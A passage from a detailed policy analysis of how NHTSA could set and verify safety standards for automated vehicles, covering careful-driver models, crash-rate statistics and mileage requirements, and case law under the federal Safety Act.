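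American carmakers complained that nobody had defined such a driver. Regulation 157 defines one for a few motorway situations. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver notices the risk once that car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have avoided a collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

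Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) when a car doing a steady 12 metres per second moves into its lane. The automated car is closing the gap at 8 metres per second and has to lose all of that speed before the gap reaches zero. With closing speed $v$, delay $\tau$, build-up time $T$ and full braking $b$, the gap it needs when the other car's drift becomes noticeable is

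$$g = v\left(\tau + \frac{T}{2}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{bT^2}{24}$$

For the Regulation's driver, $\tau$ is 1.15 seconds and the needed gap is 15.7 metres. The next table compares that driver with three others who brake just as hard but start after different, illustrative delays.

| Driver | Delay before braking (s) | Gap needed (m) | Starting gap of 18 m | Starting gap of 14 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
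| Fast automated system | 0.5 | 10.5 | Avoids collision | Avoids collision |
| Regulation 157's careful driver | 1.15 | 15.7 | Avoids collision | Hits at 11 mph |
| Slower but attentive person | 1.5 | 18.5 | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 17 mph |
| Person looking at a phone | 2.5 | 26.5 | Hits at 18 mph | Hits at 18 mph |

The speeds are those of one car relative to the other. If the gap is 18 metres, the careful driver avoids the collision with 2.3 metres to spare, so a system that crashed would fail. At 14 metres the careful driver also crashes, so under the Regulation's model a system would not fail for crashing, even though a fast-reacting one could have stopped in time.

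The model is attractive to lawmakers because it replaces a vague phrase with a calculation, but it leaves out much of what careful drivers do. A good driver sees a slow truck ahead in the next lane, guesses that the car behind it will pull out, and slows down before any of the model's thresholds is crossed. The delays in the table start too late to capture this anticipation.

Regulation 157 now describes two driver models, but there is only weak evidence that they resemble real drivers. In simulations of 38 cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash, one of the models generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed three times. A system could therefore match that model and still hit a car that an ordinary driver avoided.

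### Models built from more human data

Waymo uses a different imaginary driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo (2022) introduced a method for estimating how quickly such a driver responds in an emergency. The method measures response time from the moment events begin to contradict what the driver expected, and the time varies with how fast the evidence builds rather than being fixed. An attentive driver responds quickly to a car that swerves across a lane marking, but may be unsure for a second or two about one that drifts gradually.

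In simulations of fatal crashes, the NIEON driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent. Comparison with NIEON is a harder test than the crash-rate comparison because the modelled driver is never drunk, tired or distracted. But Waymo built both the model and the system it was compared with, so a regulator who wanted to use NIEON would need someone outside Waymo to check the model's response times against recordings of real drivers.

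NIEON, a model of a perfectly attentive driver, has no crash rate. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles people drive with full attention, since the same person may be attentive at one junction and distracted at the next. A crash-rate limit therefore can't use NIEON as its benchmark. The model is useful only for judging particular situations, on a track or in simulation.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026) proposes replacing hand-written driver models with a "driver foundation model", a large AI model trained on recordings of human driving. It criticizes the existing models for handling interactions among only one to three road users and for ignoring comfort and traffic flow. The data come from drones that hover over roads and had recorded more than 7.5 million trajectories by January 2026. Given a scene such as a merge on a snowy night, the model would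 produce a range of human responses, and a developer could see whether an ADS's response fell at, say, the 5th or the 95th percentile.

This is a position paper, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained or tested the full model. The drone data partly suit the purpose, because an overhead camera records every vehicle at once and people don't change their driving for it. But the footage can't show whether a driver is drunk or looking at a phone, so a model trained on everyone will learn from bad drivers too. Someone would still have to decide which percentile counts as careful. A neural network would also be harder to write into a regulation than a delay of 1.15 seconds, because its outputs could change each time it was retrained.

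Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a simpler approach. The researchers sampled a set of test cases from human driving, giving different weights to safety-critical moments and everyday driving, and compared automated systems with the human average in each case. This avoids having to invent a hypothetical driver, but it has all the faults of using the average as the yardstick.

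### A low bar or a late one

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues against using the average driver as the yardstick. It says nobody would question an ADS's safety if the system only had to beat drivers at their worst. Waymo wanted to compare its system with a "nominal safe driver" instead.

Bad drivers can raise an average a good deal. Suppose impaired and distracted people drive 5 per cent of the miles and account for 40 per cent of the injury crashes. (Both numbers are illustrative, as nobody has good mileage figures for either group.) Starting from Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the yardsticks would be as follows:

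| Human group | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo, at 0.67 | Another fleet, at 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 3.77 | 82% lower | 15% lower |
| Sober, attentive drivers | 2.38 | 72% lower | 34% higher |
| Impaired or distracted drivers | 30.2 | 98% lower | 89% lower |

The choice of human benchmark hardly matters for Waymo, but it determines whether the other fleet passes, which is the kind of system a legal minimum is meant for.

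RAND's modelling favours letting the weaker fleet drive, since even a small improvement on the average human driver saves lives. But this assumes that the fleet replaces average driving. The fleet would prevent 27 injury crashes per million miles if it carried people who would otherwise have driven drunk, but add 0.8 if it replaced sober taxi drivers. Robotaxis probably replace both kinds of driving, in proportions that vary by city and time of day.

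Professional drivers are a sensible yardstick for robotaxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) made an early comparison of Waymo and Cruise with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services in San Francisco. The data for such comparisons are hard to get. Waymo says that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash types. Regulators could fix that by requiring ride-hail companies to report their drivers' crashes and mileage.

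Some robotaxi riders would otherwise have taken a bus. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts the Insurance Institute's results but calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard", and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. It also reports that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving around empty than Uber's and Lyft's. This is a good argument for funding buses but is less useful for setting a vehicle standard, because NHTSA has to decide whether a car drives acceptably, and even a car that drove as well as any car could might be less safe than a train.

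A stricter yardstick makes more sense for a robotaxi fleet, which competes with sober professionals, than for a private car, which might replace a drunk driver. It also makes more sense for some kinds of evidence than for others. If a system hits a cyclist when any attentive person would have braked, the fact that drunk drivers hit cyclists too doesn't excuse the crash. NHTSA could require a fleet's crash rate to beat the area average, since those data exist, and use a careful-driver model in its competency tests, which don't require accumulated mileage. A system would then have to reduce total harm and also avoid mistakes that a careful person wouldn't make.

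How long the careful-driver tests would delay a system would depend on how many situations they covered. Testing a handful of cut-ins and pedestrian crossings should not delay a good system for long, but requiring it to match an attentive person in every conceivable situation could keep it off the road permanently, because nobody could finish the tests.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and other groups

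Koopman and Widen's objection to averages, that a fleet can reduce total injuries while shifting risk onto vulnerable people, does not seem to apply to Waymo at present. Its figures for injury crashes over 271.3 million miles show every group doing better, though not equally:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
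| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

The cyclist result is much stronger evidence than the Insurance Institute's, which rested on three crashes. Nine crashes is still a small number, but even the 95 per cent upper bound of about 16 is only a quarter of the 65 expected. Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, so the improvement is smaller for people in cars than for people on foot.

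A future fleet might do worse. A good reason to protect each group separately is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not chosen the risk and gain only if the automated car drives better than the one it replaced.

Taken literally, though, a rule that no group may be worse off would ban a fleet that prevents 900 injuries a year to people in cars but causes one additional injury to a cyclist. That ban would be hard to defend to the 900 people who would be injured without the fleet. It would be better to investigate why the risk to cyclists rose, and to restrict the fleet only if the evidence showed a real and sizeable increase. A regulator that checks many groups must also expect a few bad results by chance. If a fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of ten groups, and each check had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about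 40 per cent.

A "no worse off" standard would also let an ADS drive as badly around each group as people do now. In a city where drivers routinely pass too close to cyclists, an ADS could do the same and comply. The local benchmarks from the start of this section have a similar flaw. A limit of half the human rate would allow 3.4 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.0 in Phoenix, so the people who already face the most danger would get the weakest protection. A national ceiling on top of the local limits would correct the worst cases.

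Some groups, such as wheelchair users and children walking to school, have no benchmark. Police data can't provide a useful crash rate for them because they are in few crashes and nobody counts how often they encounter cars. A fleet's record will provide little evidence about their safety for years, so NHTSA would do better to run track tests with a child dummy and a wheelchair.

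## How many miles are needed to prove a crash rate

A fleet must drive about 1.5 million miles without a police-reportable crash to prove that it crashes less than half as often as human drivers do. To prove the same about deaths, it must drive about 480 million miles without a death. The method is the same in both cases, and the second distance is longer only because deaths are much rarer.

### The rule of three

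Suppose a fleet's true crash rate is one per million miles. It won't have exactly one crash in every million miles, because luck plays a part. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of $k$ crashes in $n$ miles at a true rate $\lambda$:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}$$

Over a million miles, this fleet has a 37 per cent chance of no crashes, a 37 per cent chance of one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. These chances hold if the true crash rate stays constant and one crash doesn't make another more likely.

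A clean record may therefore be luck. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a record this good would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For a fleet with no crashes, the formula reduces to $e^{-\lambda n}$, so the bound is the rate that solves

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda n = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To find the crash-free mileage that proves a given limit, divide 3 by the limit.

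Human drivers in the Insurance Institute's study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Half that rate is 2.03, and dividing 3 by 2.03 gives a requirement of 1.5 million miles. The human rate in 2024, the study's latest year, was 4.02, which gives the same answer. For deaths, the national rate was about 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023. Half that rate is 0.63, which requires about 480 million miles. The requirement would rise if people drove more safely. At the 2013 death rate of 1.09, it would be 550 million miles.

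The national death rate is an imperfect benchmark because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Proving that an automated driving system has half that rate would take about 270 million miles without a fatal crash.

These are minimum figures, and each event raises them:

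| Events so far | Miles needed for police-reportable crashes (millions) | Miles needed for deaths (millions) | Miles needed for vehicles in fatal crashes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 476 | 272 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 753 | 430 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 999 | 571 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 1,669 | 954 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 2,692 | 1,538 |

A single death adds 277 million miles to the requirement, and even a very safe fleet is likely to have some deaths. A fleet with a quarter of the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 476 million miles without a death. It would need about 3 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that it meets the limit. For police-reportable crashes, a fleet with Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million miles would need only about 20 million miles.

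### The 2016 estimates and Waymo's mileage

The best-known mileage estimates come from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which RAND published in 2016:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
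| A rate below people's, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the fleet has an 80 per cent chance of success. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles of driving would not support statistical conclusions about safety. But Kalra told Congress in 2017 that safety would probably be easy to show once the vehicles were widely used.

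That has turned out to be right for injuries, and Waymo has now passed every figure in the table for injuries and crashes. Its driverless total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. At that pace, nearly 4 million miles a week, the total would be around 350 million by early December. Reaching the 11 billion miles needed for deaths would still take 55 years at 200 million miles a year, though the fleet is growing.

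Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes too. Humanoid Liability describes one in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, that September, after the motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo and was hit by another car. Waymo was apparently not at fault in Tempe, but the crash still counts towards its rate. If these were the only two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure of 2.2. Waymo's record therefore can't yet prove that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a comparison based on deaths alone.

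Serious-injury crashes, which include fatal ones, are a good substitute for fatal crashes alone. Waymo's figures imply that its vehicles had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.029 per million miles, far below half the human rate, which is 0.21.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is so large partly because they assumed an improvement of only 20 per cent. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to detect, but their formula becomes unreliable when the improvement is large. For a fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million they require of a fleet with no deaths. The formula uses an approximation that they recommend only when more than 30 events are expected, and fewer than one death would be expected from this fleet over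 177 million miles. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

They also warned that the human crash rate is itself an estimate. Sampling error in the human data matters little. Waymo tested this with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and found that the uncertainty in its comparison hardly changed once the human data covered more than 100 million miles. Unreported crashes and changes in human driving are harder to deal with because collecting more miles doesn't correct for them.

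### Software that keeps changing

Waymo used many versions of its software over its 271.3 million miles, but the Poisson calculation assumes one driver with a constant crash rate. A long record can therefore hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 162 injury crashes in 270 million miles, a rate of 0.6 per million. An update raises the true rate to 2.0, above a limit of 1.9 (half of Waymo's human benchmark). After 10 million more miles, the fleet will have had about 20 more crashes, but its overall rate will be only 0.65.

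Waymo defends pooling miles across software versions by arguing that recent miles make up most of its total and that smaller samples have less statistical power. It also points out that researchers studying emergency braking combine several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating a technology's past benefit. But a legal limit has to apply to the software now on the road, and pooled data can show that this software complies only if it is no worse than earlier versions, which is still in doubt.

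A large fleet can use only part of its miles. Waymo's March and June figures suggest about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles between them, or 0.53 per million. The upper bound for that quarter is 0.73, well under a limit of 1.9. An outside count over a longer period is similar. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, in probably more than 100 million miles.

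Testing one version at a time is also feasible for injuries. If a new version had Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, it would need about 5.6 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of meeting the limit. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about ten days. For serious injuries, the version would need about 45 million miles, which would take the fleet nearly three months, and another update may have arrived by then. A new company with 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about a year to check even the injury rate.

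The regulator would need mileage for each version. The federal report on the Tempe crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the system as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", so NHTSA can already sort crashes by version to some extent. But Waymo publishes its miles by location, not by version, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for Version 10. The hardware is also changing. In July 2026, Waymo said it had begun testing its sixth-generation system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist aboard.

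### New cities, freeways and snow

A fleet's crash record is weaker evidence of its safety in places where it hasn't driven. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas, none of which gets much snow. In July the company said it would soon start driverless operation in four more cities, including Denver, where snow is common. Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would make the estimate of the fleet's crash rate there more precise, but would provide almost no evidence about its crash rate on Denver streets in January.

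A fleet with no serious-injury crashes in a city may still have driven too few miles there to show that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over Waymo's 67 million miles, so a fleet with the same crash rate as humans would have had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two over Waymo's 8.6 million miles, so a fleet with the human crash rate would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

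One remedy is to borrow evidence from elsewhere, but give it less weight. Jang's insurance-pricing paper does this with credibility theory, which insurers use to combine a customer's own record with the record of a larger group. In its simplest form, the weight on a city's own record is

$$Z = \frac{N\tau^2}{N\tau^2 + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of crashes there and $\tau$ measures how much true crash rates vary between cities. The remaining weight, $1 - Z$, goes to the average for all cities. If $\tau$ is 0.3, so that a typical city's rate is about 30 per cent above or below the average, ten local crashes get a weight of 47 per cent. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the same ten crashes get only 9 per cent.

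When estimating the crash rate in a new city, Jang's full model also gives more weight to data from similar cities. It divides each city into cells about 460 metres across and describes each cell by its roads, land use, pedestrians and past crashes. A small neural network then learns to represent cells as similar if human drivers have similar crash rates in them. The model treats software versions much like cities, with each version's rate varying around a common average.

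This assumes that places that are alike for human drivers are also alike for an ADS. That may be true of busy junctions, but people and software have different weaknesses. A street outside a row of bars is dangerous because drivers there are drunk, while confusing roadworks might be easy for people and hard for a robotaxi. The treatment of software assumes that a new version resembles earlier ones, so it would be slow to detect an unusually bad release.

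The results also depend on choices made before looking at the data. With a standard default for how much cities might differ, Jang's predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude, so the paper assumes a narrower range of differences. Sharing evidence between cities clearly improved crash predictions compared with treating each city separately. But Jang estimates that detecting the benefit of the learned similarity measure would take about 12 cities, and the data covered only four.

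An insurer can accept this because it can change the premium next year. But a manufacturer that must certify compliance would be relying on a value of $\tau$ that experts could reasonably dispute. Borrowed evidence is better suited to deciding how many cars a company may start with in Denver than to proving that those cars meet a limit there.

The number of miles needed also depends on the strength of the evidence from before deployment. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's question to ask how much driving adds to people's existing confidence in a car. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is either 0.3 or 2 per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, an assessor who began 90 per cent sure of the lower rate should be 98 per cent sure, while one who began 50 per cent sure should be only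 85 per cent sure. The researcher and colleagues have since extended the method to cover changes in the car or its use, but they still find strong claims hard to prove. If a regulator used this method, the number of miles a company needed would depend partly on the quality of its audited safety argument.

### Checking a running total

A 95 per cent bound limits the chance of a wrong pass to 5 per cent for a single check. Waymo updates its totals every quarter, and a regulator would probably check a fleet regularly too. Each check gives a fleet whose true rate is exactly at the limit another chance to pass by luck. If the regulator checks a running total at equal intervals and crash counts are large, the chance that the fleet passes at least once is about 12 per cent after four checks and 17 per cent after ten. The model clause, with two fixed dates a year, would slow this increase but not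 prevent it.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s to inspect wartime production. The regulator chooses an unacceptable rate $\lambda_1$ and a comfortably good rate $\lambda_0$, then keeps a running score:

$$S = k\ln\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\,n$$

Each crash raises the score and each crash-free mile lowers it. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 2 injury crashes per million miles and the good rate is 1. After $k$ crashes in $n$ million miles, the score is $0.69k - n$. For error rates of about 5 per cent in each direction, the fleet passes if the score falls to −2.94 and fails if it rises to 2.94. The test continues while the score is between those values. Six crashes in the first million miles would be enough for the fleet to fail.

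The regulator can check this score every day without increasing the error rate, but the fleet has to drive further to pass:

| Crashes so far | Miles to pass a single planned check (millions) | Miles to pass the sequential test (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

That is a reasonable tradeoff, particularly since the test can also stop a bad fleet early. The test still assumes a constant crash rate, so a major software update should start a new one. A fleet that has passed would also need a new test, because its driving could get worse later.

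The regulator must also choose the outcome in advance. If a company could choose between injuries, airbag deployments and police-reported crashes after seeing the results, it would have several chances to pass at every check. Waymo's release notes (2025) record that it refocused its website on the most severe outcomes in June of that year. That change was sensible, but Waymo's practice of publishing human benchmarks before it has enough miles to use them is a better model.

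### Crashes that come in clusters

The Poisson model also assumes that crashes happen independently, but two cars running the same software may fail together, and they can even be in the same crash. On 16 November 2026, an oncoming car in Phoenix hit one stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. A count of crashed Waymos would record this one collision as two events. Crashes involving two cars from the same fleet will happen more often as fleets grow.

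A shared software fault is a greater concern. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 stalled Waymo cars across the city on the same evening. Suppose some other rare condition, such as freezing rain, caused 30 injury crashes in one night. The rule of three would then apply to such nights, not to crashes. Even if no such night had occurred in 271 million miles, the record would rule out only conditions that arise more often than about once in 90 million miles. A condition that arose that often could therefore cause 0.33 injury crashes per million miles, half of Waymo's present rate, without having appeared in the record so far.

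Miles are a poor measure of exposure to conditions that could make many cars crash at once. A thousand cars driving through one ice storm cover many miles but experience only one storm. Analysts can account for clustered crashes by treating each day in each city as a single observation, which raises the upper bound on the crash rate if crashes tend to happen on the same days. This method accounts only for clusters that have already happened. To assess others, a regulator would have to identify what could make every car fail at once and test the cars under those conditions, in simulation or on a track.

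### Near misses

Hard braking and narrow escapes happen much more often than injuries, so they could reduce the mileage that a test requires. If a fleet had 100 near misses for every injury crash, a regulator could estimate the near-miss rate with about a hundredth of the miles. To turn it into an injury rate, the regulator would also need to know how often near misses lead to injuries:

$$\text{injury rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times \text{share of near misses that become injuries}$$

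The share of near misses that become injury crashes can change with the software. Suppose a fleet has 50 near misses per million miles and one in 100 becomes an injury crash, giving 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. An update reduces near misses to 30 but makes the cars react later in those that remain, so one in 20 becomes an injury crash. Near misses have fallen by 40 per cent, but the injury crash rate has tripled to 1.5. The count of near misses also depends on how they are defined. If they are identified by hard braking, a car that never detects a pedestrian and narrowly misses them will not record one.

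Some evidence from human drivers suggests that near misses indicate crash risk. In the 100-Car study, researchers at Virginia Tech recorded ordinary people's driving for about a year and found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. But most of the crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence about injuries. The ratio of crashes to near misses may also be different for an ADS than for human drivers.

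The severity of actual collisions is probably a safer guide. Waymo estimates how much each vehicle's speed changed in a collision, which it describes as one of the most important predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. In 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. A regulator could estimate each collision's probability of injury from the speed change and add up the probabilities. Collisions in which nobody was hurt would then also provide some evidence. If a software update made impacts harder, the regulator might detect this before the injury count rose.

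This would work better for comparing versions of the same system than for comparing the system with people, because Waymo says nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how many human crashes fall below 1 mile per hour. NHTSA could use such measures, along with accelerated testing in simulation, to decide when a new version needs closer attention, and use the injury count to prove that a system meets a legal crash rate.

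## Whether each kind of standard fits the Safety Act

An injury count can prove compliance with a legal crash rate only if the law lets NHTSA set such a rate. The Safety Act, now part of the U.S. Code, requires every standard to be practicable, to meet the need for motor vehicle safety and to "be stated in objective terms". Before issuing a standard, NHTSA must also consider the available safety information and whether the standard is reasonable and appropriate for the type of vehicle it covers.

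The Act defines a standard as a minimum level of performance for a vehicle or vehicle equipment. NHTSA can probably treat an ADS as equipment, which would let it apply a standard to the software developer as well as the vehicle manufacturer. Anyone harmed by a standard can challenge it in a federal appeals court, and manufacturers' challenges in the 1970s produced much of the law on what the three criteria mean.

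### Airbags and truck brakes

The leading case on objectivity is the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). NHTSA had ordered carmakers to protect people in crashes without relying on seat belts, which in practice meant airbags. The court held that NHTSA may require performance that takes further research to reach, as long as it doesn't require the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. The court rejected the carmakers' argument that the agency could require only existing technology.

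The carmakers won their challenge to the crash-test dummy because its specification allowed a very stiff neck or a very flexible one. The neck affected the forces measured in the head, so the same car could pass with one dummy and fail with another. The Sixth Circuit held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, follow a rational procedure, and depend on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. NHTSA had promised not to penalize a manufacturer if the agency concluded that differences between dummies explained a failure. The court called that promise "illusory" because it left the agency to make as many as three subjective judgements.

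Truck makers challenged the air-brake standard in the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978). The standard specified the grip of the test surface by a "skid number". The court accepted this measure as objective, even though a road with exactly that grip is hard to maintain. But it ruled the test impracticable, because grip changes with time and use, and a manufacturer could be sure of passing only by testing on a slicker road than the standard required. NHTSA replied that it left a margin by testing on a road with more grip than the standard required. The judges wanted that margin written into the standard, since manufacturers need criteria they can "rely upon with certainty".

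The Ninth Circuit also struck down the required stopping distance from 60 miles per hour. Most manufacturers needed new antilock brakes to meet it, and these often failed on the road. One freight company checked its trailers and found that 65 per cent of the antilock devices malfunctioned. NHTSA had tested three tractor-trailers. The court held that the agency must find out whether vehicles built to its standard are safe in use. By that reasoning, if NHTSA required an ADS to brake earlier for pedestrians, the agency would need road data to check that the rule wasn't causing worse crashes than it prevented.

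The need for safety is the easiest criterion to meet. In the truck case, studies and common sense about heavy vehicles that stop slowly were enough, without direct evidence of how many crashes shorter stops would prevent. But courts do examine the technical record. If NHTSA based a following distance on recordings of human drivers, it would have to show the court the evidence, so data that companies insist on keeping secret would be a poor basis for a pass mark.

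These rulings are old, and each binds only the federal courts in its own region. But NHTSA quotes the Sixth Circuit's definition of objectivity, so that definition is about as settled as any point of law in this area.

### What a manufacturer certifies

In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer couldn't certify a vehicle unless the agency could run its own tests on it. This was a problem for cars without steering wheels, because the test for electronic stability control uses a machine that turns the wheel. NHTSA (2020) withdrew that position in a December notice and returned to one it had held since the early 1970s. Under that earlier position, NHTSA must follow the test procedures when it checks a car, but the manufacturer may certify by other means, such as simulation or engineering analysis, if it uses reasonable care.

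The car must still comply. If NHTSA buys one and it fails, the manufacturer has to recall the model. Careful certification protects the company only from penalties. The notice also doesn't waive any actual requirement, so a car with no brake pedal still fails a standard that requires one.

NHTSA must give manufacturers fair notice of what its standards require. In 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to enforce a recall of Chrysler cars because NHTSA hadn't made clear how it would set up a seat-belt anchorage test.

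Courts now give less weight to agency interpretations such as the 2020 notice. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. NHTSA's long consistency on the point should help its case, but a judge would decide the question independently.

### Driving tests and permitted failures

Track tests fit the Act best, because instruments can measure a gap between bumpers or record a collision. They still raise some legal difficulties.

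"The car must not hit the dummy" is an objective requirement even if some cars meet it only most of the time. A manufacturer could argue that the results are not repeatable because an ADS may respond differently each time to the same situation, but NHTSA has the stronger argument. The variation here comes from the car, not from the measuring device as it did in the airbag case.

The practicability requirement is harder to meet because even a good ADS may occasionally fail a run. The University of Michigan group's cut-in test has 108 runs, three for each of 36 cases. An ADS that fails one run in 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least one of them. A fair rule would state how many runs NHTSA will do and how many the car may fail.

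It is unsettled whether the Act allows a standard to permit some failures. The question came up in *Wagner Electric Corporation v. Volpe* (Third Circuit, 1972), a case about flashers, the small devices that make turn signals flash. An industry standard that NHTSA had adopted required 17 flashers in a random sample of 20 to pass, and then 17 in a second sample of 20. NHTSA removed the allowance for failures, reasoning that the Act forbids anyone to make equipment that doesn't conform, and that a few failures in one batch reveal little about total production. The second reason has merit, since a sample of 20 would pass 87 per cent of the time even if a tenth of all flashers were bad. Because no factory could make every flasher perfect, the agency also weakened the performance requirements.

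The Third Circuit set the change aside because NHTSA's public notice hadn't mentioned the weaker requirements. The judges thought the Act probably let NHTSA balance tougher performance against a tolerated failure rate, at least in some cases, but they expressly left the question open.

The test equipment needs to be specified as carefully as the scoring. A pedestrian dummy must look the same to cameras, radar and lidar in every laboratory, or it will repeat the problem of the flexible neck. The Ninth Circuit also wanted the rule to specify details such as the curve of the test road and the time between runs. Owens's suggestion of closing a public street for an occasional test would therefore suit a defect investigation better than a compliance test.

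Small manufacturers may need another way to certify. In the truck case, companies that turned bare chassis into dump trucks couldn't afford to road-test each one, and the court told NHTSA to write an acceptable alternative into the rule. A company that installs another firm's ADS in its shuttles would be in much the same position.

### A crash rate as a property of a car

If a manufacturer can certify a braking system by simulation, it can presumably certify a forecast of its fleet's crash rate in the same way. This would address what looks like the worst legal problem with a crash-rate limit, which is that the manufacturer must certify before the fleet has driven anywhere. The manufacturer would face a recall if the forecast proved wrong, but manufacturers already take that risk with every part that might fail to meet a standard.

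Under a crash-rate standard, it is hard to say which car has broken the rule, because the Act requires each vehicle to comply and a crash rate describes a fleet. The flasher case is the closest precedent, but it only partly helps, because a test can tell the good flashers in a batch from the bad ones. The cars in a robotaxi fleet may all run the same software, and the one that crashed may be no worse than the others.

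NHTSA could answer that the expected crash rate belongs to each car, because the software determines how each one drives, and that the fleet's record is only evidence of that rate. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves the agency unable to test an individual car. A robotaxi that drives 150 miles a day covers about 55,000 miles a year. At a limit of 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, a car exactly at the limit would have a 92 per cent chance of going a year without an injury crash, and a car with ten times that crash rate would still have a 44 per cent chance.

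Manufacturers could also point to the 1975 fuel economy law, which NHTSA administers too. Congress wrote fleet averages into that law. The Safety Act contains nothing similar, so a court might infer that Congress meant each vehicle to comply on its own.

Objectivity depends partly on what the limit counts. A limit on police-reportable crashes would probably not be objective, because people have to judge which crashes qualify. A limit on airbag deployments would avoid that judgment, because the car's electronics record them. But nobody can exactly duplicate a year of traffic. NHTSA could argue that the same record always gives the same answer, but the record itself depends on luck and on other drivers. The Sixth Circuit's definition, read literally, favours the manufacturers.

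Luck also affects whether a standard is practicable. If a rule required a manufacturer to prove its fleet's safety, the manufacturer would have to aim well below the stated limit to be sure of passing. The Ninth Circuit rejected the skid-number test for a similar reason.

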